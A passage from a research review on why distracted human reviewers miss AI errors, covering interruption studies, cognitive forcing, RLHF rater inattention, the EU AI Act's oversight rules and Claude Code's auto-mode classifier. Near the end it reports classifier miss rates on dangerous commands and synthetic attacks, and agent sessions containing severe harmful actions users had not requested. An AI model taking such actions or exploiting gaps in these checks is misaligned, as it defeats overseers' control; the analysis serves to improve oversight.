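Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating cognitive load from the situation instead of monitoring the person. Their example is a submarine sailor who has to review AI-generated explanations of possible cyberattacks on top of other duties. They reject body sensors as invasive and impractical in that setting. Their system would estimate the crew's load from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, how many vessels it is tracking and how often it has manoeuvred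 in the past hour. When the load was high, the system would show the sailor fewer low-value alerts.

An office version could use the doctor's calendar, the number of drafts waiting, or whether she has opened the draft on her phone. Conklin and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they say the rules need calibrating against how well people review. The bigger difficulty is that being busy is not the same as being careless. In the prescribing experiment, omission errors were associated with lower load, so a monitor based on workload would have flagged the wrong students.

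An employer could also plant known errors and count how many a reviewer catches, as the vendor did with one dangerous command in Anthropic's tester study. This measures the catch rate directly, without a camera or keyboard log, but it can't warn reviewers about the review they are doing now. It also takes many planted errors to estimate one person's catch rate well. Someone who catches six out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

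### The cost in privacy

In these studies, more intrusive measurements were not consistently more useful. *Looks Fine to Me* used first-person video, eye tracking and a heart monitor, but the signs that best separated good reviews from bad ones were time and gaps in typing, which can be measured without that equipment. On present evidence, employers would have a weak case for putting cameras on people who review documents.

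Keyboard logs can be intrusive too. Liu and colleagues analysed the number of keys people pressed and the length of the text they copied, but their software also stored the characters people typed. Their participants had agreed to this for an experiment, but in a doctor's office the same log would contain patients' medical details, and on a personal phone it could capture private messages. A monitor could avoid much of this by storing only counts and times and running only inside the reviewing app. Hospitals often already record who opens which patient's file, so recording whether the doctor opened the medication list might reveal little new.

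It also matters who sees the results. Uber's later system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. For reviewing, a private reminder would intrude less on privacy, but a reviewer could ignore it. A report to a manager would be harder to ignore, but it would give people a stronger reason to learn how to pass the software's checks. If more than half of the warnings are false, as in the estimate above, reports to managers would also get careful reviewers into trouble.

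## Which changes to the reviewing situation help people catch errors?

The doctor's hospital could change the conditions in which she checks, instead of watching for signs that she has stopped checking. It could keep colleagues away, hold back her notifications, show her where she left off, or hide the AI's answer until she has formed her own. Researchers have tested versions of most of these measures, but seldom on distracted people, and often without counting how many errors people caught.

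### Fewer interruptions

Airlines ban non-essential conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing, and some hospitals have tried something similar for nurses giving medicines. In *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017) tested a programme on eight wards of a teaching hospital in Adelaide, four of which were randomly chosen to receive it. Nurses on those wards wore "do not interrupt" vests and learned ways to divert interruptions, while information sessions and reminders told staff and patients about the programme.

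*Reducing interruptions during medication prescribing, preparation and administration* (McMullan, Raban and Westbrook, 2021) describes a trial by Westbrook and colleagues of a programme to reduce interruptions to nurses giving medicines. Before the programme, nurses were interrupted 57 times per 100 medicines given, and about 88% of these interruptions had nothing to do with the medicine. Unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 medicines on the wards with the programme, and went from 51 to 53 on the other wards. The trial did not measure errors, so it can't show whether patients were safer. Nurses found the programme's vests hot and cumbersome, and only 48% of those who answered a survey wanted the programme to become hospital policy.

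A later trial did count errors. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 hospital units that used vests and posters with 15 that did not. Nurses made errors with 7.09% of doses in the units with vests and 6.23% in the others, which is not a significant difference. However, the vests did not significantly reduce interruptions either, so the trial can't show how reducing interruptions would affect errors.

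By Berdot and colleagues' counts, nurses in the trial made errors with 6.9% of interrupted doses and 6.5% of uninterrupted ones. Interruptions may therefore have caused few errors in these units, in which case removing all of them would have helped little. But this comparison isn't randomised, and nurses may have taken more care with interrupted doses.

Most of the evidence in favour of such programmes is weaker. McMullan and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, 24 of which compared a ward before and after a change, with no control group. One of these reported 66% fewer errors after nurses started wearing tabards (sleeveless overgarments) bearing a similar message. A randomised trial of a 20-minute online course on handling interruptions found no effect on interruptions or clinical errors.

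Giving a medicine is also different from checking an AI's draft, and a phone's "do not disturb" setting is less trouble than wearing a vest. But the setting would still block useful interruptions along with useless ones. A nurse calling to say that a patient has collapsed should get through, even if the doctor is halfway down a medication list.

### Better timing

Holding a message until a natural break avoids some of this problem, because the doctor still receives it, and at a time when she has less in memory that it could disrupt. St. John (2005), in *Interruptions, Distractions, and Attention Management*, lists the scheduling of interruptions among the field's main design questions, but does not present it as a proven remedy.

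The best evidence comes from Jenkins and colleagues' brain-scanner experiment. People made far fewer errors on permission requests that arrived just after they had recalled a code than on requests that arrived while they were still holding it in memory. They had to check the request itself, so this result applies most directly to an AI agent that asks for approval. For messages that interrupt a check, the only evidence is Li and colleagues' more general finding in favour of breaks between tasks.

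In the experiment, the researchers knew when each person was holding a code, which ordinary software can only estimate. An app for reviewing drafts can detect when a doctor presses "Send", but not when a programmer has finished a thought. The kind of break also matters. In Jenkins and colleagues' online experiment, people were more likely to respond while waiting for something to load than between activities.

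Holding messages until the next break delays them. If the doctor spends two minutes on each draft and messages arrive at random, each message waits a minute on average. If a programmer writes for 20 minutes at a stretch, her agent's requests wait ten minutes on average, and the agent may do nothing in the meantime. She may also get several requests at once, which could tempt her to rush through them.

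### Help with resuming

Some interruptions are unavoidable, so another approach is to help people resume from the right place. Prakash and colleagues tried this after finding that interrupted nurses missed planted errors. About two months later, after 30 minutes of training, 19 nurses did the same checks with equivalent errors and interruptions. For most of the checks, they worked in a transparent booth and followed a fixed order. Their software made them check every item and showed which medicines they had already verified.

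| Planted error | Caught when interrupted, without help | Caught when interrupted, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine name | 12 of 18 | 15 of 19 |
| Wrong dose | 14 of 18 | 18 of 19 |
| Too little medicine in a syringe | 2 of 18 | 8 of 19 |
| Wrong volume set on a pump | 1 of 18 | 8 of 19 |

For the two volume checks, the catch rate rose to 42%, close to the 50% and 44% when nurses weren't interrupted. The booth was meant to keep people away, but the actors interrupted the nurses as often as before, so fewer interruptions can't explain the gain. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the software reminded nurses what they still had to check.

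The evidence is promising but limited. The reported p-values, 0.038 for the syringe and 0.012 for the pump, match a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test gives about 0.06 and 0.02. The nurses used all the changes together after training, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The experiment also did not measure false alarms.

A different aid was for nurses to read a patient's details aloud when checking identity. They did so 74% of the time, and 6 of 19 missed the error, compared with 6 of 18 before they had this aid. Such an aid may fail when people need it because they have to remember to use it.

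When an AI agent keeps working during the interruption, its supervisor also needs to know what has changed. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) tested two ways to show these changes to people supervising four simulated drones. Both had a timeline with a bookmark for each event, such as a new threat, and clicking a bookmark showed the map as it was then. One could also replay a period at about ten times normal speed.

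Nine students each left the room six times for a two-minute task. Those with either aid later reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. With about three people per version, this difference could easily be due to chance. The aids also did not significantly shorten recovery. Recovery tended to be slower with an aid when the change was simple, and several people found the timeline cluttered. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events that matter to the supervisor's goals. They also cite a 2005 experiment in which a written list of events worked better than a video replay, probably in part because people had to watch the whole video to find the important moments.

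A coding agent could give its reviewer a short list of deleted files, new permissions and failed tests, with links to the details. The list would help someone catch up after an interruption, but might not help them recognise an error. With the agent-log interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built, people found errors faster but didn't find more of them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

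The doctor might catch more errors if she had to decide which tablets the patient should take before she saw the draft. Designs like this are called cognitive forcing because they make people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. They are meant to reduce anchoring, in which the first answer people see shifts their judgement towards it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied these designs for AI advice in 2021.

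*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such designs. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and only on request for the other half. They requested it 26.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves. When they requested advice, they tended to follow it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. In the second experiment, 77 people could request a score showing how similar the AI judged the faces to be, but this did not improve overall accuracy either.

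In the third experiment, 86 people sometimes had to decide alone first and then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The catch rates below are calculated from the shares of decisions that Kokje and colleagues report.

| | Advice shown with the faces | Own decision first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers caught | 72% | 62% |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 6.0% | 4.3% |
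| Sensitivity (d') | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| Decision criterion (c) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Decisions correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, they caught a smaller share of its errors, although their overall accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly. They needed more evidence before they ended up disagreeing with the AI, and their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hardly changed. This was partly because of the design. Participants deciding alone disagreed with 74% of the AI's wrong answers, then gave up some of these correct judgements once they saw its advice. When they made the same mistake as the AI, nothing prompted them to look again.

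This weakness should matter less for a draft than for a yes-or-no question, because a doctor who lists the patient's tablets herself is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake as the AI. But she would then be doing much of the work the AI was meant to save her.

A less drastic option is to change how the advice is presented. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such changes in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and then answered again. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw a reminder to verify it, red highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, or an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers cases in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer.

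| Form of advice | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have rejected more correct advice. Only the reminder, which was one sentence long, led people to reject more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice. This result may not be reliable, because the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04), Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and the reminder had no clear benefit in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. People may also stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.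 Leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the bean task.

None of these participants had a second task or were interrupted. A busy reviewer might benefit more from being made to think, or might resent the extra step and rush through it.

### Paying people to use their own judgement

An experiment with hurried people suggests that both can happen. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which people sometimes do best to accept an AI's answer even though their own would be more reliable. This happens because thinking takes effort. A person should accept the AI's answer when

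P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI is the AI's chance of being right, P_H is the person's chance if she works out the answer herself, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and she values the effort at one penny. She should then accept the AI's answer unless she is about 17 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. A bonus for correct answers that she works out herself can remove this gap.

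In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. One group received no bonus, another could earn one on every image, and a third could earn one only on images where the AI's confidence was low. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, the third group was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the group with no bonus. But the third group completed fewer images (23.6 against 25.4) and reported a higher cognitive load.

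Some people took the bonus without doing the thinking, by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. This pattern made up 45.4% of answers when every image carried a bonus, 31.8% when only some did and 17.3% when none did. Some of these people may have genuinely agreed with the AI.

The gain in accuracy is also less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.001 suggests. The gain was a quarter of a standard deviation, which would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.17 with groups of 60 people. The analysis probably counted its statistical weights as extra participants. The drop in how often people simply accepted the AI's answer was much larger and would be significant either way.

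Another weakness of the targeted bonus for oversight is that it gives people no extra reason to check wrong answers given with high confidence, because Holstein and colleagues offered it only where the AI's confidence was low. The doctor's draft might well carry no bonus, since the mistake about the tablet is stated as plainly as everything else in it.

### Pointing without answering

A system can also direct people's attention without suggesting an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, a chess program showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important but suggested no move. In the rest, players got no help.

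Showing players the best move and warning them that a position was critical both improved play. Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Players who got only the warning slowed down and thought, and they also played better afterwards. For experts, the warning gave more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Novices gained less from it, presumably because a warning is of little use to someone who can't work out how to respond.

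A reviewer's version might mark the sentence about the tablet with "compare this with the medication list". This would help the doctor notice that the sentence needs checking, and she has the expertise to check and correct it. But the chess program could pick out the critical moments because it played better than the humans, and a system that knew which sentence in a draft was wrong could correct it without the doctor. The highlighted words in Bo and colleagues' experiment suggest that signs of uncertainty are a poor substitute for knowing where the errors are.

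Marking sentences by how much harm an error would do may work better. The app could flag every statement about medication, whether or not it detected a likely mistake. It would have to use few flags, or the doctor would learn to ignore them. She might also assume that an unflagged sentence is safe, as the prescribing students did when the software gave no alert about a dangerous medicine.

Poulidis and colleagues say that attention signals need time and effort to work, and that a direct recommendation may be better when someone has little of either. This is a serious limitation here, because a distracted reviewer is short of both. Players in the chess experiment also had no competing task, and the experiment measured the quality of their moves, not whether they detected errors.

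### Planted errors with feedback

Airport screening systems sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Software could do the same with errors in AI drafts, as long as it stopped every planted error from reaching a patient. Reviewers would learn the result each time, which goes further than using planted errors only to measure their catch rate.

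Adding drafts with planted errors might help in two ways. Errors become more common, so checking turns one up more often, and reviewers get feedback they don't get in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 drafts a month, four of which contain real errors. Adding 20 drafts with planted errors would raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 11%. At two minutes a draft, checking them would take her an extra 40 minutes a month.

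The closest evidence about AI comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where pay and feedback together roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. But those people had no distractions, and they got feedback on every answer, which is far more than occasional planted errors would provide. Prakash and colleagues also planted errors but gave no feedback on them. They acknowledge that the unusually high number of errors may have made the nurses more vigilant as the experiment went on.

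Reviewers could also learn the wrong things from planted errors. If most of the errors are wrong doses, the doctor will get better at finding wrong doses but may overlook tablets the patient has stopped taking. If they look artificial, she may learn to spot them by their style. And if they only make her expect more errors, she will object on weaker evidence and reject more good drafts as well. An employer could detect this last problem by tracking how often she rejects correct drafts, and could draw the planted errors from real mistakes reviewers had missed.

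### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the six measures by the strength of the experimental evidence that they help people catch errors. Experiments on distracted or interrupted people count most.

| Rank | Measure | Most relevant result | Tested on distracted or interrupted people? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better timing | Wrong responses fell from 22.9% to 8.8% (Jenkins and colleagues) | Yes | Messages and agents wait |
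| 2 | Help with resuming | Catch rate for wrong volumes rose from 11% and 6% to 42% (Prakash and colleagues) | Yes | Training and extra steps |
| 3 | Planted errors with feedback | Rejection of wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3% with pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | No | Extra work, learning the pattern |
| 4 | Attention signals | Better chess moves, during and after the signal (Poulidis and colleagues) | No | Neglect of whatever has no flag |
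| 5 | Own judgement first, or delayed advice | Catch rate fell from 72% to 62% (Kokje and colleagues) | No | More effort, less use of correct advice |
| 6 | Fewer interruptions | No fall in errors (Berdot and colleagues) | Yes, in real hospital units | Blocking urgent messages |

Timing ranks above help with resuming because the same people worked under both conditions and the researchers changed little else. However, the result comes from just 24 people judging browser permissions. Feedback ranks third on indirect evidence, and a trial with planted errors could easily change its rank.

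Reducing interruptions comes last because no trial has yet both reduced them substantially and counted how many errors reviewers catch. It may still work. Interruptions clearly harmed some of the nurses' checks in the simulation, so removing them ought to help with checks of that kind.

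## What should oversight designs assume about human reviewers?

Even the better-supported measures left many errors uncaught. Interrupted nurses who had new software and a fixed order of checks still missed more than half of the wrong volumes. Anyone who relies on a person to catch an AI system's errors therefore has to estimate how many that person will catch at work and decide how to handle the rest.

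Many oversight designs don't estimate how much attention reviewers will pay. An approval prompt protects a programmer only if she reads it, yet the testers in Anthropic's study stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A hospital that has doctors sign off on AI drafts relies on them to open the medication list, even if they have only four minutes and a phone distracting them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell users to review and double-check outputs but give them few means of doing so. Lawmakers and the companies that train AI models also rely on people to pay attention.

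### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

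Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this wording requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, not to reduce the bias itself. Awareness may achieve little, since many of Manzey and colleagues' students followed a wrong diagnosis despite explicit warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will only notify overseers that the bias exists, though they argue that the requirement of effective oversight demands more.

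Article 14 mentions competence only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems in general must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

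Neither article mentions workload, breaks or interruptions, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to check, but this is not explicit in the text. The gap matters because deployers control the workload and the working environment, while the only duty that names automation bias applies to providers. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers also have an implied duty to enable awareness of that bias.

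Either duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, so a court would probably rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of many decisions. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs showed that a reviewer had approved 40 long drafts in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that the reviewer had checked them.

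As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety law. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

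Much everyday reviewing may fall outside Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

### The people who rate training data

Many companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns from those choices to score answers. The company then trains the AI to produce answers that score highly. A rater's inattention can therefore affect answers that the rater never sees.

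The evidence on multitasking comes mostly from online workers doing tasks other than checking AI outputs. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016) surveyed 848 research participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers asked about their own behaviour reported multitasking for 21% of their time on studies, while those asked about other workers estimated 41%. Participants in laboratory studies reported much less, 2% in a campus sample and 8.5% in a community sample. Workers may understate their own multitasking or overstate other people's, so the true figure is uncertain. The survey did not measure whether multitasking made their answers worse.

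In *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing*, Gould, Cox and Brumby (2016) found that workers switched to another task every five minutes on average. They also found indications that more frequent switching made the work worse.

Lascau, Gould and colleagues (2019), in *Monotasking or multitasking*, surveyed 317 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and found that many liked to switch between tasks often. The marketplace also pushes them to switch, because new jobs appear at irregular times and workers have to claim them before someone else does, so a person who concentrates on one job may lose the next.

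Companies that collect ratings try to remove careless raters. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, and the choices were an essay, a text about booking a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks.

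Such tests identify people who aren't reading at all. Someone half-listening to a podcast can still tell an essay from a recipe, but may miss a false date in the essay. Harder tests are difficult to write because, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains, raters have different preferences and there is usually no correct answer to compare them with.

Collecting more ratings helps if raters' lapses are unrelated and favour neither answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could instead push many raters in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove this shift. They focus mainly on stress and have not yet tested the idea, but the same mathematics applies to distraction.

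Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads more smoothly. Attentive raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time and distracted raters 30%, and 60% of ratings come from distracted raters. The overall share choosing the correct answer is then

p = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

In the usual kind of reward model, the correct answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the correct answer. With attentive raters, p would be 0.8 and the difference about 1.39. With this mixture of attentive and distracted raters, p is 0.5 and the difference is zero, so the reward model gives both answers the same score, and collecting more ratings would not change that. If distracted raters chose at random instead, p would be 0.62 and the difference about 0.49, which still favours the correct answer.

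Nobody can tell from most preference data which case is closer to the truth, because companies seldom record raters' breaks, workload or time on task. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar risk that arises after a product's release. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, further training could make the AI's plans more confident and easier to skim. Reviewers would then find errors even harder to notice. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened.

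### How many errors get through

The same invented catch rates illustrate how much a reviewer's attention matters. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of errors when attentive and 30% when distracted, and they are distracted in 60% of reviews. If errors are equally common in both kinds of review, distracted reviewers see 60 of the wrong outputs and attentive reviewers see 40.

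| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, always attentive | 100 × 0.2 | 20 |
| One reviewer, distracted in 60% of reviews | 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, both always attentive | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, distracted independently | 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 25 |
| Two reviewers, distracted at the same times | 60 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 31 |

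A manager who assumes that a single reviewer is always attentive expects 20 of 100 errors to pass, but 50 do. If she adds a second reviewer and assumes that both are always attentive, she expects four to pass. If she knows that each reviewer misses half the errors on average, she may multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and expect 25 to pass. That is right only if the two reviewers get distracted independently of each other.

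When both reviewers are distracted at the same times, 31 errors pass. The first reviewer misses 50 errors, 42 of them while distracted. The second reviewer is also distracted when checking those 42, and therefore catches only 19 of the 50, or 38%.

Colleagues on a ward share its alarms, its busy hours and often its deadlines. Having two of them check separately, as Article 14 requires for biometric matches, doesn't change these shared conditions. In the example, one undistracted reviewer misses fewer errors (20) than two who share distractions (31), and does half the work. If the second of the two reviewers works somewhere quiet and is always attentive, the pair misses 10.

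Even 31 may be optimistic, because the calculation treats all errors as equally hard to find. If some errors are hard for almost everyone to spot, a second reviewer will tend to miss the same ones as the first, even in a quiet room.

### Leaving routine actions to an automatic check

An automatic check avoids some of these shared conditions because a busy hour doesn't distract software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, and that its performance did not decline over long sessions as the testers' did.

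Besides having a higher catch rate, this approach shows people fewer routine prompts, which should leave more of their limited attention for decisions they are better at judging. Users already push back on plans much more often than on single commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little to the check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch.

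Still, a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands is not enough by itself where one mistake could destroy a company's data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. The comparison with the testers doesn't show how many safe commands the check would have blocked.

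Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

Reviewers may also have to resume checking at a difficult moment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. A programmer who has been writing a report for an hour then has to judge a repeatedly blocked agent while knowing little about what it has been doing. She might notice an unfamiliar prompt more than the sixtieth routine one, but Anthropic's published comparison does not cover this.

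If people reviewed only plans, later checks would have to catch many of the errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Only 37 of the errors began while the agents were setting the scope of the task or planning, and some of that planning may have happened after work had started. A person who approved the initial plan could therefore have prevented at most those 37.

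The same study gives some support to automatic checks. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures, but they did not run such judges, so the study gives no catch rate. It also shows that detection is not enough, because something raised a concern in 31% of the runs but no response removed the underlying error.

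It is also unclear who is responsible when the classifier allows a harmful command. If a programmer approves a command that deletes a database, her employer can blame her, but if the classifier allows it, she may never have seen the command. Anthropic warns in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, but does not specify who would bear the loss.

Driving is a partial precedent. Kahn and colleagues note that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for crashes. But the US road-safety regulator concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement", and Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023. The regulator treated foreseeable inattention as a problem with the product as well as with the drivers.

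If we apply this reasoning to agents, the vendor would be responsible for the classifier's foreseeable misses, because only the vendor can measure and improve the classifier. The employer would be responsible for what it allows the agent to reach, such as a live database that the task doesn't require. The programmer would be responsible for her instructions and for the decisions she was given the time and information to make. Courts and contracts may divide responsibility differently, but the parties should settle it before an accident, or the blame may fall on whoever was at the keyboard.

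### Redesigning agents around people's limits

Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks as a supplement, but want developers to give the needs of human overseers the same priority as the capability of agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice and knowledge its operator has when it fails.

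The proposals cover both software and working conditions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, instead of interrupting the reviewer for each one. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI to maintain their skills. They could also drop targets for the number of outputs approved, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval.

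Several of these measures, such as enforced breaks, work even when a reviewer can't tell that she has become careless. This is a strong advantage, since most of the programmers who submitted code with a silent defect were confident in it.

But some of these proposals may not work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's, but a version of that measure lowered the catch rate in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment. Extra steps also take time, and users can avoid them, as most Claude Code users have done with at least some permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A company that adds extra steps may lose customers to one that doesn't.

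They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The experiments on complacency partly support them, because practice alone did not eliminate it. Their evidence that using AI erodes people's abilities is weaker, and includes self-reports and early results from brain recordings. The case for giving reviewers better conditions does not depend on that claim, since even a skilled reviewer can lose her place or skip a check.

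### When a reviewer gives false assurance

All these proposals may take the human reviewer for granted. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules can make a flawed system seem acceptable. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its oversight works, and that the public or its representatives then decide whether to approve it.

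In the worked example, an agency might refuse to use a system that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, but accept it if a reviewer reduces them to 20. If 50 get through, the promise of review has led the agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. The people affected by those 50 errors would have been better off if the agency had used neither the reviewer nor the system.

EU law has a version of this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a provider can decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. If the reviewer defers to the system, the exemption depends on a review that provides little protection. The EU's top court took a more practical view in a data protection case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It looked at whether a score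 had decisively shaped a lender's decision, even though a person formally had the power to decide.

However, removing the requirement for human oversight could remove the only person with the authority to stop a harmful decision. Even the distracted reviewer in the example catches half the errors. Green's alternative also depends on people, because officials must approve a system in advance, and they can't foresee everything that will go wrong with it. His argument is therefore a better reason to stop treating a reviewer as proof of safety than to remove the reviewer.

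### Sending work to attentive reviewers

A fourth approach is to adapt oversight to changes in a reviewer's attention. Software could look for signs of distraction, then hold an output for later or send it to someone else. Unlike a compulsory extra step on every output, this would leave reviewers alone while they are working well. Gould, Cox and Brumby tested a simple version in which software showed workers a prompt encouraging them to stay focused, but only when it detected that they were multitasking. The workers then switched tasks less often.

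The gain depends on how well the software recognises distraction. At the rates estimated earlier for a monitor based on pauses, it would flag 74% of distracted reviews and 26% of attentive ones. In the worked example, that is 5,480 of the 10,000 reviews, including about 33 of the 50 in which the reviewer missed an error. If an attentive colleague checked all the flagged outputs and caught 80% of their errors, between 23 and 24 of the 50 errors would remain.

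That is less than half of the original 50, but most of the reduction comes from having an attentive second reviewer, and only a small part from the monitor. If the same colleague checked 5,480 outputs chosen at random, about 28 errors would remain. At the busiest hour, there may be no attentive colleague to send the work to.

Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers could learn to satisfy the monitor, as drivers did. Routing drafts by known conditions, such as keeping medication drafts off phones during clinic hours, would avoid much of both problems but would also delay some drafts that a doctor could have checked well.

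### What a design could state and test

These approaches can work together, but each needs evidence from the setting where people will use it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They say testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", although they doubt that lawmakers will demand it for every high-risk system.

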